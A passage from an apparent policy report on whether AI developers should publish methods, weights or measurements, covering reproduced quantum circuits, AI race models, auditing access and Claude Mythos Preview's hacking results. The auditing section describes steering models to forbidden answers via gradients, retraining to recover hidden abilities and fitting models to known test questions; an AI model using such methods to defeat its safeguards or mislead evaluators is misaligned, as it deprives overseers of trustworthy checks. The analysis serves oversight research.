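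Google withheld the circuits, the step-by-step designs behind these totals. It instead published a zero-knowledge proof, so that others could check that circuits of this size existed without seeing them. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, the paper behind the announcement, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) argued that it was now prudent to stop publishing the details of improved attacks. But defenders still needed estimates they could trust to plan.

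About two months later, Schrottenloher (2026) published a full design with code in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. The figures below are for one step, which the whole computation repeats 28 times.

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, version with fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, version with fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
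| Google, version with fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, version with fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer gates.

Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the original improvement, congratulated Schrottenloher in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) and wrote that his own team had not expected the secret to last the year. Circuits for different purposes share many components, so an improvement to one tends to help with others. A few months before the announcement, Gidney's team had published the key idea in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Anyone who read that paper with elliptic curves in mind could apply the idea to them, as Schrottenloher did.

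Gidney thought the method would not have stayed secret even without this clue. Quantum computing is a small field, and announcing a solution while refusing to share it could easily multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists can also make it much easier to find. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. A zero-knowledge proof also identifies someone who knows the secret, whom criminals or a hostile government could then threaten.

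"We should just publish openly," Gidney concluded. This is a change of position for an author of the March paper, although he had agreed to withhold the circuits only as a compromise after others questioned whether publishing was wise. He still accepts part of the case for secrecy. He puts the chance that a quantum computer capable of such attacks will exist within years at between 10% and 50%. If one does, some companies won't have replaced their cryptography in time, and published details might help attackers more than defenders.

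Good evidence supports Gidney's point about attention. According to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026), the company Eigen Labs launched an open contest on May 30, just before Schrottenloher's paper appeared, to improve on such circuits. The contest scored entries with software that Google had released alongside its proof, since that software calculates the resources any circuit needs.

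*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 people, working with AI agents, then tried to minimise the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. By July 26 they had reduced this score from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, less than half of Google's 2.993 billion. The contest set a slightly easier task than Google's, so this comparison somewhat overstates their lead. A version closer to what Google's circuit does needs 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates. Its score is still about a third lower than Google's, though the two teams count resources differently.

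As AI agents improve, others will probably reproduce results of this kind sooner, because a program can score each attempt quickly. A training method is harder to find this way, since testing a single idea may require training a model.

### What these cases can't show

In all of these cases, someone published a reproduction. Outsiders may not notice when a method stays secret for years and nobody matches it, particularly if the developer never announced the result. So these cases can't show how often secrecy fails, and Gidney's conclusion rests on one experiment in secrecy that failed quickly.

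The first reproduction may also come well before the first public one, because a company that privately reproduces a rival's result has little reason to publicise it. OpenAI knew about most of the GPT-2 replications only because it had talked to the people responsible. Anyone worried about well-funded attackers should therefore treat a published lag as an upper limit.

It is also hard to tell how much the announcements helped, because the people who reproduced the results may already have been close. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used for R1 in early 2024, months before OpenAI announced o1. Nvidia trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion weights in August 2019, which suggests that size alone was not a major obstacle for a large company. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Schrottenloher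 had just co-written another paper on the same quantum problem. Someone new to the problem would presumably have needed more than two months.

The timing of the Google case suggests that the announcement helped. Gidney dates his discovery to about a year before June 2026. For roughly ten months, nobody outside Google knew of the improvement and nobody published a match, although the paper containing the key idea was available for part of that time. After Google announced the result, Schrottenloher matched it in two months. This is only one case, and he might have done so without the announcement, but it fits Gidney's view that people benefit from knowing that a solution exists.

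Other results may stay exclusive for longer if reproducing them takes a lot of computing power. Retraining GPT-2 cost $50,000 at most, and designing a quantum circuit takes a lot of expertise but comparatively little computing. R1 required a strong pre-trained model, which few organisations had. These barriers fall over time. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, drew attention to code that could retrain the smallest GPT-2 at that price. But that was five years after GPT-2's release, and a developer usually needs a lead of only a year or two. A result that depends on the most expensive training runs of 2026 could stay exclusive for longer than GPT-2 did, although the developer's main competitors, the few other companies that can afford such runs, could still reproduce it.

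The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 should be harder to rediscover than Google's circuits, because outsiders don't have a precise target and few organisations could build models like the unreleased ones that found the weaknesses. But the secret has to last at least until the companies have moved their own systems to safer cryptography in 2027, and longer if they want to protect everyone else. Google's secret would not have lasted that long. Other researchers also now know that AI models can find weaknesses of this kind, and Gidney thinks that sort of information is the most useful.

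### What withholding the weights protects

Competitors can rediscover a method, but nobody can deduce a model's billions of weights. Someone who wants to run a closed model on their own machines has to steal the weights or pay to train a substitute. Withholding the weights therefore keeps a model away from people who lack the skill or money to build one, even if the developer has published every detail of the method.

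Solaiman and colleagues found that people who discussed misusing GPT-2 on public forums showed limited technical understanding. They would probably have struggled to reproduce the model from a paper, but might have managed to run a file someone else had prepared. Skilled and well-funded groups were much harder to observe, and withholding the weights was less likely to stop them.

Keeping the weights private also lets a developer control how the model is used after giving people access. The developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, and nobody else can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Withholding the method gives the developer none of this control. It mainly slows down competitors who could train their own model.

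Both protections weaken once someone else releases a comparable model. After DeepSeek published R1's weights, anyone with suitable hardware could run and modify a strong reasoning model, even though OpenAI had not released o1's weights.

A leak can also end the protection suddenly. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. A developer can't recall weights once people have copied them, but someone who learns a leaked method still needs the data and computing power to use it.

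Distillation lets a competitor acquire some of a model's abilities without its weights. A developer could rule this out completely only by keeping all outsiders from using the model, which would mean giving up the income from selling access.

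## Does the announcement make competitors race?

Even when an announcement hides the method, rivals learn that the result is possible and something about how far behind they are. Knowing that it is possible gives others a reason to try for it, as Gidney thought had happened with Google's quantum circuits. The effect of learning the distance is harder to predict, because a rival may give up if it learns it is far behind, or skip safety tests to get ahead if it learns it is close.

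### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

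A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard has two options:

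- It can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − D, for an expected payoff of about s − D.
- It can stay behind and let the leader win, for an expected payoff of (1 − e)s.

The laggard stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − D, which simplifies to:

s ≤ D/e

In the paper's model, the leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing the race, which is D/e, or full safety if D/e is more than 1. If D = 0.2 and e = 0.8, that level is only 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.05, for a payoff of 0.05, which is the same as the (1 − 0.8) × 0.25 = 0.05 it gets by staying behind. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the laggard could overtake for a payoff of almost 0.3, compared with 0.1 for staying behind.

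In this example, the laggard never builds anything, but the threat that it might is enough to make the leader give up three quarters of its safety.

Under this formula, if publishing the method let the laggard close half the gap, D would fall to 0.1 and the leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.125. Hiding the method therefore makes this race safer, provided both sides already know each other's capabilities. Halving the enmity would help more, raising the safety level to 0.5.

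### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues went on to ask what happens on average when teams know more or less about each other. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, and a team gains relatively little by cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.8:

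| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 38% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 63% | 27% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 35% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has no particular reason to gamble.

The comparison between the other two rows depends on μ. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. If everyone's capability is public, a strong leader also takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, and close finishes remain fairly common. Public information can be safer when μ and enmity are both low, which is an exception to the paper's summary that information increases the danger.

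When capabilities are public, adding competitors makes the race more dangerous. The average gap between first and second place is a third of μ with two teams but only a sixth with five, so the leader has less room to take precautions without losing its lead.

### When a visible gap calms the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but added luck. The leader's chance of winning is:

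1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Each side's score is its capability minus its safety, and the lead is the difference between the two scores. The parameter m measures how "decisive" the race is. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m approaches infinity, the model reduces to the earlier one, and the leader's safety is again D/e.

Luck weakens the temptation to cut corners, because a small gain in speed no longer guarantees victory. Luck also changes the effect of information. When both sides can see the gap between them, some rivals learn they are far apart and compete less, while others learn they are close and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In the example they plot, where m measures decisiveness, public information is safer than private information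 below m = 6 and more dangerous above it. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information.

They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. An AI company can have a serious accident while testing a model that never becomes the best. Each side then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. Safety falls by up to 40% in the version where nobody knows their capability, enmity is 0.8, and both sides contribute equally to the risk.

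Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with episodes from the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would conclude it could not compete. He didn't back up the boast. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration. The United States turned out to be close, and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race.

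These cases are weak evidence at best. The missile boast and Sputnik involved the same two countries in the same month, so it is hard to tell which event the Americans were responding to. Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the gap in space technology as small partly because the United States caught up quickly, but nobody knew in October 1957 that it would. A programme can also speed up without becoming less careful.

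The missile case is still a useful warning about capability claims that nobody can check. A rival may believe such a claim and still not be discouraged, particularly if it thinks losing would be unacceptable. Secrecy can lead a country to overestimate its rival in the same way, even when the rival hasn't boasted. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

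### Which model fits an unexplained capability?

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model fits better, because luck plays a large part in AI research and no announcement so far has ended the competition. But neither model deals directly with the news that something is possible. The closest case is the one in which teams don't know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was like this, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. An announcement removes some of that ignorance, even if it doesn't reveal the method. In both models, teams that learn their own capability take at least as much risk as before, so an announcement probably makes a race more dangerous in this respect.

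When a developer announces a model, its rivals learn roughly how far ahead or behind they are, which could make them race more or less. The developer doesn't learn what its rivals have built but not released, so it may believe it has a comfortable lead when it has none, or cut corners to stay ahead of a rival that is actually far behind.

A lot depends on how decisive developers believe the race to be. Customers can switch to another company's model within weeks, which suggests that a small lead isn't worth much. But if AI systems can improve themselves, a small lead could grow quickly, and a developer who expects this has a strong reason to take risks. Developers are thinking about this possibility. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

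In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) argued that the effect depends on what a developer is open about. Openness about source code and science, "and possibly capability", could make the race so close that a developer can't win if it uses any safety method that slows it down. He expected openness about safety measures and goals to help, and favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work. On this view, a developer that announces a capability but hides the method avoids the risks of sharing source code and science, and accepts the less certain risk of revealing capability. If it also withholds its safety techniques, it gives up the benefit of sharing them for no obvious reason.

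Hiding the method keeps the gap between the leader and its competitors wide, which can reduce or increase the risk depending on how hostile they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe, and finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind holds back unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap increases the risk if the two sides are bitter enemies. Withholding the method might therefore calm a commercial competitor but alarm a foreign government.

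A leader could also use its secrets to bargain, which it couldn't do if it had already published them. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement, because each side does better by keeping to it.

### What happened after Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 is a natural test, because the company described what the model could do and restricted who could use it. Competitors' responses are hard to separate from work already under way. Pre-training alone takes weeks or months, so a rival model released that spring was almost certainly in development before the announcement. But competitors can change their access rules and public statements within days.

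| Date in 2026 | Event | Was it a response to Mythos Preview? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | OpenAI's pre-training starts to improve much faster | No, it came first |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | |
| August | OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warn of a "limited window" for strengthening cyber defences | Possibly, but it is a call for defence |
| September | OpenAI says its Astra model has reached a "critical" level of cyber ability, and reserves the strongest functions for trusted testers | Possibly, especially the access rules |
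| September | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models | No, the alleged copying goes back to at least late 2024 |
| November | OpenAI limits a cybersecurity model to vetted users | Possibly |

The February date comes from Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), published by the evaluation group METR. They fitted two straight lines to the pre-training losses that OpenAI released in November. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

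Cotra and colleagues dated the models by their release, so the work behind the improvement must have begun even earlier. The Mythos Preview announcement did not start the improvement, but it could have added to it, since a fit with a single turning point would not reveal a smaller change in April.

OpenAI's limits on access look more like an imitation of Anthropic's caution than a race to release. Its leaders also wrote on November 30 that they had paused training and evaluation of the company's most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A company willing to skip any precaution to catch up would not have paused. But both companies were preparing to sell shares and had reasons to look responsible, and OpenAI could have rushed in May and still paused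 in September.

OpenAI's chief executive responded directly by dismissing Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing". If he believed Anthropic was exaggerating, OpenAI had less reason to hurry. He may instead have wanted to play down a real lead while his own researchers worked to close it. OpenAI did not say in this remark or in the November statement that it had brought forward a release or shortened its tests because of Mythos Preview, but a company would have little to gain by admitting that.

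The announcement's effect on Chinese developers is harder to judge. The alleged distillation started more than a year before Mythos Preview, so the announcement can't have prompted it. Restricted access probably made Mythos Preview harder to copy than an ordinary product, because a company can't open thousands of fraudulent accounts for a model that only selected organisations may use. Chinese developers therefore learned that such a model was possible but lacked their usual way of learning from it. The race models suggest that they would then invest more in their own research, but the distillation campaigns don't show whether they did.

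The 2026 sequence is weak evidence about racing. It fits with rivals having copied Anthropic's access policy, and it rules out Mythos Preview as the trigger for OpenAI's acceleration. In the models, the most important measure is how much safety each developer gave up, and release dates don't show that.

### Publishing measurements to slow the race

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried the opposite approach and published internal measurements in the hope of slowing down together. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, gave the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring what their models do. Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve.

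In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to compute a model's loss. For each token in a text the model has not seen, the model assigns a probability to that token based on the words before it, such as the probability of "chocolate" after "I really like". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale.

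OpenAI's figures, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists them, are easier to understand when converted back into typical probabilities:

| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability of the correct next token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

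A few percentage points separate a 2023 chatbot from a system that solves open problems, so the improvements are more significant than they look. At the pace Cotra and colleagues estimated for 2026, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months.

Both publications are themselves partial disclosures:

| | Pachocki's publication | Kaplan's publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it reveals | Loss for 13 models, including one unreleased model | Loss for Claude models since 2023 and scores for general capability, including three unreleased models |
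| What it withholds | The test data and the training methods | The test data and the training methods |
| Could a rival check it? | No | No |

A rival can't recompute the figures without the raw models, from before post-training, and the text each company used for the test. The Rupture Brief reports that both companies tested on private computer code. Their figures can't be compared directly either, because a loss of 0.8 may be easier to reach on one company's code than on the other's. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the way a model splits text into tokens affects the score, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change it made to this method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI admits its test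 set is small.

Rivals can learn a good deal from figures they can't check. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Competitors also got a hint about the method. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from post-training and reasoning. The steep improvement in 2026 then showed that pre-training was worth investing in again. Raschka took it as confirmation that pre-training had not reached a plateau.

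Anthropic's disclosures contained similar encouragement for competitors. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's charts, drew attention to the three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The last was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. The report also relayed a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than people often assumed. This means that a developer with a limited supply of chips is closer to being able to train a frontier model than it had seemed.

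A month earlier, Anthropic had been much more worried about helping competitors. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the company, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz quotes a commentator with no inside knowledge who guessed that the redacted evidence included loss figures. If so, Anthropic changed its mind within weeks about keeping them confidential, after OpenAI had published its own.

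Kaplan described his post as "responding in kind", and this exchange is the best evidence that disclosure can lead to something other than a race. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested that rivals might agree to take more precautions than competition would allow, and warned that secrecy could hinder such an agreement by making trust harder to build. But neither company gave up much by going public, since each withheld the methods behind its results.

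Agreeing on an actual limit would be harder. Loss covers only pre-training, so developers could respond to a cap by doing more reinforcement learning afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Kaplan warned that a cap on pre-training alone could push developers onto "a more dangerous path". Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, then move quickly once the cap was lifted.

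A company would also be tempted to cross the limit secretly, because it would gain a lead over everyone who respected the limit, and its rivals would have only its own measurements to go on. Kaplan's post discusses independent testers and evaluators embedded in the companies. Anthropic had already announced plans for embedded evaluators in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said they would have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could check the published curve against the company's records without giving the test data or the methods to a competitor.

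## What can outsiders check when the model or its weights are withheld?

An evaluator embedded in a company could compare its claims with its records, but few outsiders have that access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Developers that give evaluators more access usually do so under private contracts, and can influence what the evaluators test and publish.

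### From reading documents to holding the weights

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out which tests each kind of access allows. With black-box access, auditors send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine and alter its inner workings. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the developer built, tested and uses the model. In practice, outsiders tend to be in one of five positions:

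| What the outsider has | What they can test | What stays out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published documents | Whether the developer's statements are consistent with each other and with its earlier promises | Whether the statements are true |
| Queries | Whether the model can do a given task or refuses a given request | Whether it can do more than the tests brought out; whether the model or a separate filter is refusing |
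| Queries with visible reasoning | Whether a low score reflects refusal or inability | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Permission to retrain | Whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it | What happens inside the model as it answers |
| Weights | How the model works internally; whether it withstands the most powerful automated attacks | What was in the training data; how the company uses the model |

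Outsiders who can query a model can prove that it is able to do something. If a tester gets it to break into a computer, for example, others don't have to rely on the developer's claim that it can. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access, because the results show how the system behaves in practice.

Queries are much less useful for proving that a model can't or won't do something. If one answer in 1,000 were dangerous, a tester who sent 3,000 randomly chosen requests would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would give about a thousand dangerous answers daily. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing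 the underlying fault.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use them to steer the model towards a forbidden answer instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model to check for dangerous abilities that it normally doesn't show, since developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests. If a little more training brings an ability back, the refusal training had hidden it, not removed it.

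Casper and colleagues list studies of the training data and of the developer's methods as impossible without outside-the-box access. Even if a company published its model's weights, outsiders could still be unable to check whether the model had been trained on the test questions.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, updated this scheme by separating access to the model, information about it and time. They propose three levels. The lowest combines queries with minimal information and might be enough for a minor update. The highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information and would suit a model far more capable than its predecessors. Time is often scarcer than access or information. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet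 4.5 in 2025, which is little time to design new tests or rerun ones that went wrong.

*Frontier AI Auditing* instead ranks audits by how much the auditor relies on the company's word. The lowest of its four levels of assurance is the best current practice. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### The case for keeping weights private, and what it costs

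The main argument against publishing weights is that a developer can't recall them or stop others from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. Auditors use the same kind of retraining to look for hidden abilities, so a developer can't publish weights in a form that is useful only to auditors.

Withholding a model's weights limits independent research. Casper and colleagues point out that academics have historically done most of their AI evaluation research on models with open weights, data and methods. To study a closed model, they need the developer's permission. They may also be unable to repeat a test after the developer replaces the model, so Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to older versions.

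Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, auditors can run whatever analysis they like on the developer's machines but can't copy the weights. They can carry out every attack, retraining test and study of the model's internals that they could with their own copy. Developers who have reason not to publish weights can therefore still let researchers study them.

Such access still carries risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could infer details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words, or use a version without safeguards to carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several companies might also take know-how from one to another. The researchers suggest confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and secure reading rooms, and consider the risks manageable. Their view is plausible because other industries already use such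 measures, but some technical tools for protecting secrets are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use.

Supervised access can't fully replace published weights, because the developer still decides who can study the model. When the weights are published, anyone can study it, including people the developer would not have invited.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published an unusual amount about Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model on April 7, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) was the company's first for a model it wasn't offering for general sale, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that the card was 244 pages long.

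Anthropic said it was restricting access to Mythos Preview largely because of the model's cybersecurity skills. The model could find zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's developers) and write exploits (programs that take advantage of such flaws). Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's researchers had been most concerned by the model's ability to combine exploits into complete attacks.

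According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, so outsiders had no published rule to check the decision against. Anthropic may also have given up less than it seemed to. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests the company's models for such dangers, said it had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

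Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work, so they could assess the model's hacking skills but were not permitted to study its behaviour more broadly.

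The main cybersecurity results were:

| Test | Who ran it | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducing 1,507 known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | Anthropic | 83% | 67% |
| Working exploits for the Firefox 147 browser | Anthropic | 181 | 2 in several hundred attempts |
| Complete takeover of fully patched open-source programs | Anthropic | 10 | 0 |
| Simulated 32-step attack on a company network | AISI | Completed 3 times in 10; 22 steps on average | Never completed; 16 steps on average |

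A careful reader of the Mythos Preview system card could discount the headline Firefox figure without access to the model. The card reports that Anthropic's researchers had removed the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage from an exploit, along with other defences. It also reports that almost all the successful attempts used the same two flaws, though Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when the researchers took those flaws out.

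Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws was harder to assess. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify, and published hash commitments so they could later prove what they had known.

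Anthropic also reported that security contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. If the same held for the rest, Anthropic would have more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. That is doubtful, because Anthropic's process was to send contractors the flaws it considered most severe, and the remainder may be of lower quality. Anthropic also hired the contractors, and did not state whether they had seen the model's rating before giving their own.

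flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a critic's blog post, complained that the system card contained no count of zero-days, no list of flaws and no false-positive rate. Anthropic had put the count in its other announcements, but the complaint about false positives was fair. Six weeks later, Anthropic's public dashboard supplied some of what was missing. VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* gives the figures for May 22. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidate flaws and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. More than nine in ten candidates still awaited review.

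People without access could inspect the few flaws that maintainers had already patched. One, which was 27 years old, let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Programmers could read the old code and confirm the flaw was real, but they couldn't confirm from the code that a model had found it without human help, or that the successful run had cost under $50, as Anthropic reported. For those claims, they had to trust Anthropic or someone who had used the model.

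### What testers with access found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was the most informative outside tester because it published its own account. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

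The evaluation supports Anthropic's claim that the model was a major advance, but only for attacks on weak targets. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment.

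That finding soon went out of date. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported in May that a newer version had completed the company-network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the company-network improvement from three completions to six could easily be luck. Completing Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, is better evidence of progress. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did less well than the new Mythos version. An outside tester can compare rival companies' models this way, whereas a developer usually has access to no unreleased models but its own. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* adds that both companies' models had exceeded AISI's forecasts, even though AISI had recently shortened its estimate of the doubling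 time for cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7.

Anthropic needed to show that AI had not caused a recent acceleration in the company's research progress, an important safety claim that no test of the model could check. Its policy sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of research progress into one, and progress had accelerated by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where its analysts split the data. Anthropic's most direct evidence was interviews with the researchers responsible, who credited human ideas. The system card calls this "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would give away research secrets.

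Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail, but everyone else had to take the conclusion on trust. Withholding the method stopped competitors from copying it, but also kept everyone except the reviewers from checking the safety argument, which depended on how the method was developed.

### How access changed with later models

By June 2026 Anthropic was selling a more advanced model in two versions. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacked the relevant safeguards and went to a few trusted partners. *Behold Mythos!* lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

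The public could now test Fable 5, a model closely related to Mythos 5, but mostly learned about its safeguards. A user who asked Fable 5 for an exploit either got a refusal, which didn't show how good an exploit Mythos 5 would write, or found a gap in the safeguards. Only selected users could therefore still check Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1, a later version, had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

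In October, Anthropic broadened access for specialists by introducing three tiers for qualifying security professionals, and it moved Glasswing's members into one called Specialized Access. Researchers who want to test the company's claims about hacking can now apply, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. Anthropic's product page for the November version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, still warns that the general release of models as capable as Mythos Preview "comes with risks".

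### Four companies give an evaluator inside access

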